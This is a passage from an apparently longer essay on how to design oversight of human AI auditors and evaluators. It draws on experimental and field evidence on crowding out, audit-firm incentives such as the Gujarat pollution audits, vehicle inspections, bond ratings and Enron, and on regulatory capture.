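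Neither experiment measured devotion to a cause. The Danish students who gave more to charity cheated less, but cheating in that game benefited only the cheater. Someone who would never lie about a die roll for 33 cents might still exaggerate a finding if she thought it would prevent a disaster. The concern for others that makes her hard to bribe could also make her easier to alarm. Selecting overseers for their commitment to the mission may therefore reduce leniency without reducing exaggeration.

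### Can distrust make people worse?

The economist Bruno Frey answered Hume in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997). In Frey's account, people obey the law partly because they want to be good citizens. If lawmakers presume that people will cheat, honest citizens conclude that nobody values their honesty, and some start cheating. The government then tightens the rules again, so a constitution written for knaves gradually produces them. Frey's evidence includes lower tax evasion in Swiss cantons that give citizens a more direct say in decisions. But cantons also differ in other ways, so this doesn't establish that trust was the cause.

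Samuel Bowles describes another case in *The Moral Economy* (2016). In 2001 the head of Boston's fire department noticed that firefighters' sick days tended to fall on Mondays and Fridays. He replaced unlimited sick leave with a limit of 15 days and cut the pay of anyone who exceeded it. Over Christmas and New Year, ten times as many firefighters called in sick as the year before. Bowles argues that people infer from a penalty what their employer thinks of them. A penalty can also make a duty seem like something people can pay to skip, so that someone who would once have felt guilty about missing work now feels she has paid for it.

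Bowles does not conclude that penalties are a mistake. He and Sung-Ha Hwang showed in 2008 that a planner who knows about crowding out should sometimes use stronger incentives than one who doesn't, because crowding out makes each incentive less effective.

### An experiment on the hidden costs of control

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld designed the best-known test of this idea, *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They paired people anonymously as "principals" and "agents". The agent had 120 points and decided how many to give to the principal, who received two points for each one the agent gave up. Before the agent decided, the principal could either let her choose any amount or require her to give a small minimum.

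Most agents gave less when the principal forced them to give a minimum amount. When the minimum was 5 points, agents gave 25.1 on average if left free and 12.2 if forced. With a minimum of 10, they gave 23.0 and 17.5. A selfish agent would give nothing when free and the minimum when forced, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose the minimum. About three-quarters of principals left their agents free, so they seem to have expected that control would reduce what agents gave. Similarly, an evaluator who had planned to run 25 tests might run only 12 after being told to run at least five.

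The damage from control depended on how high the minimum was. With a minimum of 20, principals gained about as many points from selfish agents as they lost from resentful ones.

Later results have been less dramatic. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the two weaker versions of the experiment three times, with 364 students in Germany and Italy. These were the average amounts that agents gave:

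| | Minimum of 5: free | Minimum of 5: forced | Minimum of 10: free | Minimum of 10: forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and Kosfeld | 25.1 | 12.2 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| Jena, first repetition | 16.7 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 14.7 |
| Trento | 11.2 | 12.1 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Jena, second repetition | 20.5 | 15.5 | 16.0 | 13.8 |

In every repetition, some agents resented control, but mostly not enough to outweigh the benefit of making selfish agents give something. In both Trento versions, principals did better when they imposed the minimum. *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, classes the published version of this work as a mixed result.

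Ploner and colleagues also ran the game with 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose, so being generous cost them nothing. In this version, control did more harm than good at both minimum levels. When the minimum was 10, agents gave 27.8 points if it wasn't imposed and 20.6 if it was. People apparently resent control more when acting on their resentment costs them nothing, much as white Americans' principles about busing came out more clearly in surveys than in protests. AI evaluators who say that close checking would ruin their motivation may be sincere but still overestimate the effect.

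### Distrust in real workplaces

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports a field experiment at a call centre business that varied how closely the employer monitored its staff. A significant fraction of employees cheated more when monitoring fell, as a model of purely self-interested workers predicts. Many others in the same job did not change their behavior. How employees responded was related to how well they thought the employer treated them in general, so fair treatment may partly explain why some did not cheat more.

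A German bakery chain provides better evidence that a firm can have too many controls. For *Is This Really Kneaded?* (2025), Friebel, Heinz and colleagues asked the chain's workers and managers to rate every checklist that shops had to fill in. The chain then dropped two of the most time-consuming and least useful checklists in a randomly chosen half of its shops. Sales rose in those shops, fewer managers left, and the researchers found no increase in measurable problems. According to RFBerlin's *When Checklists Backfire*, employees also felt more trusted by management, with the average rising from 5.2 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, and they did not seem to spend more time on production.

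These results do not show that checks in general do harm, because the chain chose to remove checklists that its own staff thought nearly worthless. *Is This Really Kneaded?* reports that all of the benefit came from shops where regional managers had predicted that removal would work, so people who knew the business could tell where control was excessive. The fall in departures may matter most for AI oversight, because experienced evaluators are scarce and can easily find other work. If a check drives principled people out, the share of self-interested overseers rises even if nobody's character changes.

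Some evidence from ordinary labour markets also counts against Frey's view. *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* describes a field experiment with data from nearly 3,000 households. Workers responded to generosity, but they worked hardest when their rewards depended on what they did, and the researchers found little sign that control backfired.

### How crowding out moves the threshold

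The earlier example of guarding assumed that an overseer's motives stay the same whatever the rules. A trusting design lost 100 with a self-interested overseer and nothing with a dutiful one, while a guarded design lost 30 and 10 respectively. Guarding was therefore worthwhile if more than 12.5% of overseers were self-interested.

Now let guarding turn a quarter of dutiful overseers self-interested. If a share *p* were self-interested to begin with, the share under the guarded design is

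p + (1 − p)/4 = 0.25 + 0.75p

The guarded design loses 10 plus a further 20 for each self-interested overseer, so its expected loss is

10 + 20 × (0.25 + 0.75p) = 15 + 15p

This equals the trusting design's loss of 100*p* when *p* is 15/85, or about 17.6%.

So crowding out changes the designer's decision only if she thinks between 12.5% and 17.6% of overseers are self-interested. At 15%, the trusting design has an expected loss of 15. The guarded design would lose 13 without crowding out, but loses 17.25 with it. At 20%, she should still guard, because the guarded design's expected loss is 18 and the trusting design's is 20. Even if guarding corrupted every overseer, the threshold would rise only to 30%, because the guarded design would then lose 30 every time.

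These figures are reassuring only because the guard works well. If a self-interested overseer could get around most of it, so that the guarded design lost 60 with her instead of 30, crowding out would matter much more:

| | Threshold without crowding out | Threshold if a quarter of dutiful overseers turn |
|---|---|---|
| Strong guard (loss of 30) | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| Weak guard (loss of 60) | 20% | 36% |

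This fits Falk and Kosfeld's finding that the weakest control did the most damage. If a developer's audit committee made evaluators sign daily declarations of honesty but let the developer choose which evaluator to rehire, it would offend the principled evaluators while barely restraining the others.

It is hard to know whether a quarter is realistic. In the repetitions by Ploner and colleagues, between 23% and 45% of agents gave less when the principal controlled them. Most of these agents had been fairly generous when free, and on average they still gave more than the minimum when forced, so control made them less generous but not wholly selfish. A quarter is therefore a reasonable guess for students who play the game once with a stranger. Evaluators have careers and colleagues, so they could react more strongly or hardly at all.

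### Designing for people who mostly comply

In *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1996) and his book *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit proposed an alternative to designing for knaves. He calls the usual approach "deviant-centred" because it starts from the worst people and subjects everyone to the sanctions those people would need. His own "complier-centred" approach starts from the people who would mostly do the job properly anyway, and tries not to spoil their reasons for doing so.

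Pettit would first use screens, which affect who gets a position and what options they have in it. For example, a court screens jurors when it excludes those with a stake in the case. He would then add sanctions, choosing ones that a conscientious person could see as supporting her work, such as the good or bad opinion of her peers. He would keep heavier penalties in reserve for the occasional knave.

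This reflects Pettit's view that most people, most of the time, don't calculate what they stand to gain. They think about what a colleague, a doctor or a judge ought to do, and act on their own interests only when something alerts them that those interests are at stake. On this view, an AI auditor can spend months thinking only about whether a safeguard works, and start thinking about her six employees' jobs on the day the client mentions next year's contract. The best design would prevent this by ensuring that the client has no future contract to offer.

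A complier-centred scheme for AI auditing might bar lead auditors from owning shares in the developer, have other auditors read and comment on their reports, and let the licensing body withdraw a licence in serious cases. It would leave most of the auditor's daily work to her own judgment.

The weak point is the sanctions held in reserve for the occasional knave, which work only if somebody notices her. A visitor can see that a nurse is absent, but an auditor who leaves a failure out of her report may leave no trace. Someone has to repeat part of her work to find the omission, and this is the kind of checking that Pettit hopes to keep in the background.

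### What defenders of symmetry can reply

People who favour symmetry can accept that distrust sometimes does harm and still deny that good safeguards express much of it. One of Falk and Kosfeld's extra treatments supports them. The negative effect disappeared when the rules of the experiment imposed the minimum on every agent and gave principals no choice. Agents resented another person's decision to control them, rather than the minimum itself.

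Many possible guards on AI overseers resemble that impersonal rule. A licensing body that assigns auditors to developers by lot applies the same procedure to all of them and judges no one's character. Random assignment also removes a temptation without anyone having to watch the auditors work. An inspector who sits in on one particular evaluator's interviews is much more like the principal who chose to impose a minimum. The reply is weaker for back-checks, where a second team inspects a sample of an overseer's work, because the criticism that follows is personal even if the sample is random.

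A guard can also make honest people more willing to act honestly. An auditor might accept less access to a model only because she expects her competitors to do the same. A rule that binds all of them removes that reason. If guarding made a quarter of self-interested overseers dutiful, and made no dutiful overseers self-interested, the threshold in the example would fall from 12.5% to about 11.8%. The gain looks small because a strong guard already prevents most of the harm that these overseers would do.

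Pettit's preference for screening raises the harder problem of how to recognise virtue. Hanna and Wang found that direct questions about bribery and success did not predict which nurses were fraudulently absent. The dice task did predict this, but partly because nobody taking it knew what it was for, and candidates for a licence would soon find out. Screening on ability wouldn't help either, since clever students in their study were no more or less honest than others.

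A licensing body can screen for facts, such as who owns shares or who worked for a developer last year, more easily than for character. Defenders of symmetry don't object to this screening, but they can point out that passing it doesn't show good character. Someone with no current conflict of interest may still want a developer's job next year.

Screening overseers for character requires a screener the public can trust, and the likely screeners all have their own interests. A government might prefer evaluators who avoid embarrassing it, and an organisation that exists to warn about AI might see good judgment mainly in people who share its fears. A developer choosing auditors for their integrity could sincerely favour those who had caused it little trouble.

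## What happens when the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor?

It is easier to find out who hires and pays auditors than to screen them for good character. In most industries, the audited firm hires and pays its own auditor. Researchers have studied the effects of this arrangement in pollution control, car inspection, bond ratings and company accounts. The best of these studies is a field experiment in western India.

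### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules limit an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and each audit team to 15 plants a year, and they allow the regulator to strike off a firm that files false reports.

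These safeguards achieved little. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Before the study began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

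Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
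- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced back-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places for a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this could happen. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the plants.

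| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit (all pollutants) | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The first row gives the share of readings, not plants, since each plant had about seven pollutants to measure. "Just below" means 75% to 100% of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particulates (soot and dust from boilers), while the back-checks found that 59% of plants were above it.

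The back-checks did not cluster just below the limit. They would have if the auditors' readings were honest and plants had cleaned up just enough to comply. An auditor can write down a reading just below the limit without measuring anything, and such a reading is low enough for the plant to pass but not so low that it looks suspicious.

The reform changed how individual firms reported, not just which firms did the audits. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Within the same firm, readings at the reformed plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than readings under the other system. A firm could have sent its more careful staff to the reformed plants, but the simpler explanation is that the same auditors told the truth only when it was in their financial interest.

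The experiment is strong evidence that an overseer's job can reward bad conduct. It does not show whether auditors were as self-interested as the people who ran the plants, because it did not compare their motives.

Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of this gap, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but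 in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

An honest AI audit would likewise affect a developer only to the extent that someone acted on it. If a government could block a release only for extreme failures, better audits might do little about moderate ones.

### Which part of the package did the work?

The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the reforms, because every treated plant got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each reform separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Better pay without checks would let auditors keep the extra money and do no better work. Back-checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements.

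There is some weaker evidence on two of the parts. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. That suggests the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks also seem to have had a separate effect. After an engineer had checked one of an audit firm's readings, the firm reported more accurately at plants under the old system too, presumably because it realised someone might check those as well.

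The project also tested more frequent government inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), an evaluation report by the same researchers, describes hiring recently retired officials to double state inspections from about two to four per plant per year. The regulator then cited more plants for violations, but in the preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers think this is because an inspection was still several steps away from a sanction. Adding overseers therefore isn't a substitute for fixing the incentives around them.

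The Gujarat experiment is also relevant to crowding out, the worry that distrust makes honest people worse. The reform subjected auditors to surprise checks and ranked them by accuracy, and false reports still fell by about four-fifths. If the checks made anyone less conscientious, the effect was small compared with the benefit. But these auditors had volunteered and were paid well, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have reacted to compulsory checks at their old, low fee.

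A larger obstacle to applying the result to AI is that a second measurement is a better check on pollution readings than on judgments about AI. Two competent engineers who sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar answers, so a large gap suggests that someone cheated. But AI evaluators can disagree in good faith about whether a model is dangerous, and an evaluator who earns a bonus for matching a second opinion might learn to guess what that opinion will be. The reform also ran for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and back-checkers might start colluding if it ran longer.

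### Drivers who want to pass

Many governments license private garages to test vehicle emissions. The driver picks the garage and wants a pass, but a false pass harms everybody who breathes the air. A developer that wants to release a model is in a similar position, since other people bear much of the risk.

*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) summarises earlier work which found that private inspectors in California failed about 20% of cars, compared with about 40% in roadside tests by state officials. The officials stopped cars at random, and drivers had nothing to gain or lose from the result. The one exception was that new-car dealers were no more lenient than the state when they tested recent models whose repairs were under warranty. The owners would not have had to pay for repairs, so they had less reason to want leniency.

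Garages also sell repairs, which gave them a reason to fail cars, but Hubbard found that the risk of losing customers mattered more. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them. Failing one extra car a month eventually cost a garage about $98 a month in inspection revenue and $47 in profit. Reputation was therefore an effective incentive in this market, but it encouraged leniency because that was what drivers rewarded.

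*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) looked at how competition affects this, using 28 million tests in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by somewhat less than 0.1 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars fail, each extra rival leads garages to pass roughly one more in every hundred cars that should fail.

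Pass rates might be higher where garages cluster because the cars there are in better condition, so the researchers looked for signs of cheating. The New York test reads a car's onboard computer, and a mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the computer's memory. This also resets several self-checks, which stay incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. A car built before 2001 can pass with two incomplete self-checks, but a newer one can have only one, so erasing the memory works better on older cars. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. It had no such effect at garages that have no customers to lose because they test only their own organisation's vehicles.

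The inspectors had little to gain personally, since most earned hourly wages and undercover operations had rarely caught them taking bribes. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier evidence that inspectors who change jobs adopt the pass rate of their new employer, so leniency seems to depend more on the garage than on the inspector. An AI evaluator who moved from a strict firm to a lenient one might also become more lenient, without deciding to lower her standards.

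A newer study from Chile finds much larger effects. The Chilean government decides how many firms can inspect cars in each area, and about half the areas have only one. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, used more than 15 million inspections to see what happened when the government let in another firm. The existing firm's pass rate for emissions rose from about 90% to 95%, so it rejected half as many polluting cars. The rise began at least six months before the rival opened, apparently because the existing firm wanted to become known for easy passes. Fine-particle pollution at nearby monitoring stations then rose by about 20%.

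The effect was strongest where a single firm had been working alone, and further rivals added little. This may explain why the American effects are so small, since most garages there already had competitors. In Barahona and colleagues' model, two firms share a fixed number of drivers, and in equilibrium either both report honestly or both cheat. They have good reason to settle on honesty, because if both cheat, they risk their licences without gaining any business. But in Chile, cheating appeared as soon as a second firm arrived.

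Barahona and colleagues conclude that each area should have only one inspection firm, chosen by competitive tender. Where that is politically impossible, they would license several firms, assign each driver to one of them, and make drivers pay to switch. The second option looks better for AI. Emissions testing is a settled technique, so Chile loses little by having one firm do it, but methods for testing AI models are still immature, and any problem a single verifier's methods missed would be missed at every developer. If developers couldn't choose their verifier, several verifiers could coexist without undercutting one another's standards.

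### Who pays for a bond rating

Bond rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, are a rare case of assessors changing who pays them. They originally sold their ratings to investors, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. In the four years between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while Moody's charged borrowers and S&P charged investors.

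*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P started charging borrowers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved a borrower about $51,000 a year in interest. Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a general change in the economy can't explain the rise.

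The study doesn't show which ratings were right, so S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid and become more accurate afterwards. But according to the published version (Jiang and colleagues, 2012), its ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees, where S&P had more to gain, or lower credit quality, where the borrower had more need of a favour. If S&P had only been correcting its earlier harshness, its other ratings should have risen too.

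The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends having borrowers pay the agencies that rate their debt. It points out that lower-rated securities defaulted more often over ten years, even among the mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. But ratings can be in the right order and still all be too high. If every rating is one step too high, investors can still tell which bonds are safer, but a pension fund that may hold only the top grade will buy bonds it shouldn't. An AI audit that decides whether a model may be released has the same weakness, because the decision depends on whether the model meets a threshold, not on how it ranks against other models.

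Having investors pay doesn't solve the problem either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold extra capital against bonds with low ratings, so they also profit when a risky, high-yielding bond gets a good rating. An AI auditor paid by a government could face similar pressure if that government wanted its country's models on the market quickly.

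### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron is the best-known failure by an auditor whose client paid it. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron was hiding debts and inflating its profits through partnerships it kept off its books, and Andersen approved the accounts. In late 2001 Enron admitted it had overstated several years of profits by more than half a billion dollars, and it soon went bankrupt.

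Andersen's staff had seen warning signs. In February 2001 some of its partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, a member of the internal group that advised Andersen's auditors on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

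The affair destroyed Andersen. Its staff had shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then its clients had left.

The size of the fees alone does not explain this. Andersen's worldwide revenue was around $9 billion a year, so Enron provided well under 1% of it, far below the 10% or 15% at which many independence rules start to apply. The Houston partner in charge of the audit relied on Enron much more than the firm did, because his standing at Andersen depended on this one client. A limit on the share of revenue an AI auditor may earn from one developer might not prevent the same problem. A large accounting firm entering the field would easily stay below the limit, but the partner running its AI practice might have only two or three clients.

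Enron is a single case, so it is weak evidence of how often auditors give way to clients, and there is no way to test whether a different auditor would have acted differently. The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to audit clients, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

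### Bias without dishonesty

Many auditors in Gujarat must have known they were making numbers up, but the partners at Andersen may have been less aware of what they were doing. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman argue that auditors seldom face a clear choice between honesty and money. They describe a "moral seduction" in which an auditor makes a series of small judgments that all seem reasonable but lean slightly towards the client. Past concessions make later ones more likely, because an auditor who objects to something she approved last year has to explain why she approved it.

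Suppose a developer claims that fewer than 5% of attempts get past a safeguard, and an auditor tests this with 200 attempts. Six clearly succeed, and another eight get partial answers that she has to classify. Counting two of the eight as successes gives a rate of 4%, which supports the developer's claim, while counting six gives 6%, which contradicts it. She could defend either count, and her contract with the developer could affect which one looks right to her even if she never thinks about it.

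Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore describe two experiments on this question in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). In the first, students playing either the seller's auditor or the buyer's auditor read identical information about a company for sale. The researchers later asked them for their private opinion of the company's value and offered to reward them for accuracy. The sellers' auditors still gave values about 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors. They had nothing to gain by exaggerating, so they seem to have believed their own estimates.

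In the second experiment, 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm judged the accounting in five ambiguous cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor. The imaginary client paid them nothing. A real client they had worked with for years would presumably influence them more, but real auditors also have to worry about colleagues and courts. In an experiment Ronald King published in 2002, players in the auditor's role became too trusting of managers, but the bias disappeared when they belonged to a group with its own norms.

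This kind of bias may also affect the carbon offset market, where companies pay for projects that are supposed to reduce emissions elsewhere. The developers of these projects choose and pay the auditors who validate them. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, and Cynthia Giles, a former US environmental official, examined 95 projects that earlier research had found to greatly overstate their benefits. All 95 were registered with Verra, the largest carbon offset registry. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that 64% of Verra's active auditors had validated at least one of the 95.

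That figure shows that the problem goes beyond a few rogue firms, but not how often auditors were wrong. An auditor with a 2% chance of wrongly validating any given project would have a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 50 projects. The study also had no comparison group of independently paid auditors. Verra objected that the research behind the criticism seemed to have "worked backward from a predetermined conclusion", as quoted by REDD-Monitor in *Caveat emptor*.

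Giles told Mongabay that auditors may read the evidence in a client's favour without consciously deciding to (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025). If she is right, good character offers limited protection. Conscientious auditors will refuse to falsify a result, but in the example of the 200 attempts nobody asks them to, and they could finish the job feeling that they had been scrupulously fair.

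Disclosure has a similar weakness. Telling the public that a developer pays the auditor doesn't change how she classifies the eight partial answers, and it may make things worse. Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). People guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to reveal this, their average advice rose from about $20 to about $24, perhaps because they expected the guessers to discount it or felt that the warning had made exaggeration fair. The guessers discounted the advice too little and earned less than when they didn't know about the conflict.

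If the bias is unconscious, it is also less clear that paying for accuracy will remove it. The students' private estimates stayed biased despite the reward, but the students had formed their view of the company before they heard about the reward. The Gujarat reform changed who the auditors worked for from the beginning, so they had no client to favour when they took their readings. An AI auditor who learns only after the testing that a second team will check her work is in the same position as the students. If a fund assigns and pays her from the start, her position is like that of the auditors in Gujarat after the reform.

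### Fees that seem to make no difference

Evidence from company accounts is much less damning. An auditor who doubts that a company will survive the next year is supposed to issue a "going-concern" warning. Companies hate these warnings, which can frighten off lenders, so an auditor who depends on a client has a reason to withhold them.

In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors who earned more from consulting for a client were no less likely to issue a warning. Neither audit fees nor total fees made a difference, and the result held up under several other analyses. DeFond and colleagues suggest that auditors' fear of lawsuits and reputational damage outweighs what they could gain by pleasing a client.

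Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found more mixed results in Australia. Auditors issued fewer warnings as their consulting fees rose, as regulators had feared. But they also made fewer mistakes, counting both warnings about companies that survived and missing warnings about companies that failed. Consulting may teach an auditor enough about a business to avoid false alarms. Counting only the warnings would have made these auditors look compromised, even though their judgments were more accurate. AI evaluators who work closely with a developer could also gain knowledge that makes their reports both milder and more accurate, so a mild report is weak evidence of bias.

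These results contradict the Gujarat experiment less directly than they seem to. DeFond and colleagues' study compared clients who paid their auditors more with clients who paid less, but every client had chosen and paid its own auditor, so the study had no assigned auditors for comparison. If the fear of losing any client makes auditors slightly more lenient, that leniency would be present at every level of fees and the study could not detect it.

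Going-concern warnings are also an unusually favorable case for the public. If the company goes bankrupt, everyone can see whether the auditor gave a warning, and investors who lost money have a reason to sue. The auditor may have little reason to protect the client, since a bankrupt company pays no fees. The finding is therefore good evidence that auditors can resist their clients when a mistake will soon be obvious, but much weaker evidence about judgments that nobody will ever check.

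### When reputation and liability are enough

Fear of exposure keeps a self-interested auditor honest only if exposure is likely enough or would hurt the auditor enough. The chance of exposure is high for going-concern warnings, but it could be very low for a lenient report on an AI model, because a model with a weak safeguard may cause no visible harm for years.

Suppose a weakness that an auditor leaves out of her report leads to a public incident one time in 20, and investigators trace the incident to her omission in half of those cases. The chance of exposure is then 2.5%. To deter her from accepting a $1 million contract in return for leniency, exposure would have to cost her more than $40 million. A small specialist firm doesn't have $40 million, so a court couldn't collect that much from it. Liability would deter a large accounting firm more, since it has more to lose.

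Who judges the auditor's reputation also matters. Drivers reward lenient garages, but investors want accounts they can rely on, so a company that hires a strict auditor may be able to borrow more cheaply. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices. An AI developer would have a similar reason to choose a strict auditor if its insurers or large customers could tell strict audits from lenient ones and favored developers that used strict ones.

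Andersen's conduct is hard to explain with this kind of calculation. Enron's fees for 2000 equalled about 0.6% of Andersen's yearly revenue, so even a 1% chance of losing a single year's revenue should have outweighed them and given the firm a reason to be strict. But the partner who made the decisions had different incentives from the firm, and if he sincerely thought the accounts were acceptable, he would have seen no risk to weigh.

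An audit firm that fears liability can guard against this by having someone with no tie to the client review its auditors' judgments. Andersen had such reviewers, including Carl Bass, but the safeguard failed because Enron could get him removed.

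## Do regulators end up serving the industries they regulate?

Enron could get a critical reviewer removed because it was Andersen's client. Government regulators depend less on the companies they oversee than auditors do, because those companies neither hire nor pay them and can seldom have them removed. However, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually get what they want from regulators too.

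### Why an industry might want regulation

*The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) starts from the fact that the state can force people to do things and companies cannot. An industry can use this power by asking for a subsidy, limits on new competitors, measures against rival products (as butter producers want against margarine), or fixed prices.

Stigler thought every industry with enough political power would try to keep newcomers out. A cash subsidy helps existing firms less than it might seem to, because it attracts new firms that take a share of it. When Stigler wrote, the board that regulated U.S. airlines had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

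A democracy may grant such requests even when the country loses overall. Suppose a rule is worth $20 million to each of five companies and costs 100 million consumers $2 each, for a net loss of $100 million. Each company would spend a few million dollars to get the rule, while no consumer would give up an afternoon to save $2, and most would never hear of it. Small groups also organise more easily, an idea Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021).

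Elections do little to correct this. A voter chooses one representative for hundreds of issues at once, so she has little reason to study any of them. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries gains ten well-funded opponents and few grateful voters. Industries therefore give political parties votes and money in exchange for regulation.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Limits were higher where farms had more trucks, where railway journeys were longer (so trucks competed less with railways), and where roads were better. These three factors explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could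 carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

Stigler's second test, on when states began licensing 11 occupations, gave his theory weaker support. More than half of the relationships were not statistically significant, and Stigler admitted that the results were not robust. His best-known sentence, that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", goes well beyond this evidence. Sam Peltzman, who extended the theory, still defends its main insight in a less absolute form, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

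Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". It also contains little about the character of officials. Economists often criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated railways, for favouring the railways. Stigler thought this made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He applied the same incentive claim to government, writing that reformers who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers".

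### How influence reaches an inspector

Stigler explained why politicians would pass rules that suit an industry. Later writers have looked more closely at how companies influence the officials who apply those rules.

Regulators can end up serving an industry partly because they need facts that only its companies have. A company decides what to measure and how to explain it, so it can mislead without lying by studying some risks more carefully than others. An official who antagonises the company may also wait longer for answers.

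Career prospects can also sway regulators, since the industry is often the best-paying employer for people with their skills. So can a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls "cultural capture". Officials who spend their days with a company's engineers may adopt the company's assumptions without noticing. Companies can also make threats, for example to sue the agency or complain to the legislators who fund it.

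These call for different remedies. A two-year ban on joining the industry removes the prospect of an immediate job, but an agency that gets all its data from the company will still depend on it just as much.

### What would prove that an industry has captured its regulator?

In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. But Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected to happen.

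Carpenter and Moss say that anyone who alleges capture should show three things:

- what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough that critics could show them to be wrong
- that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted
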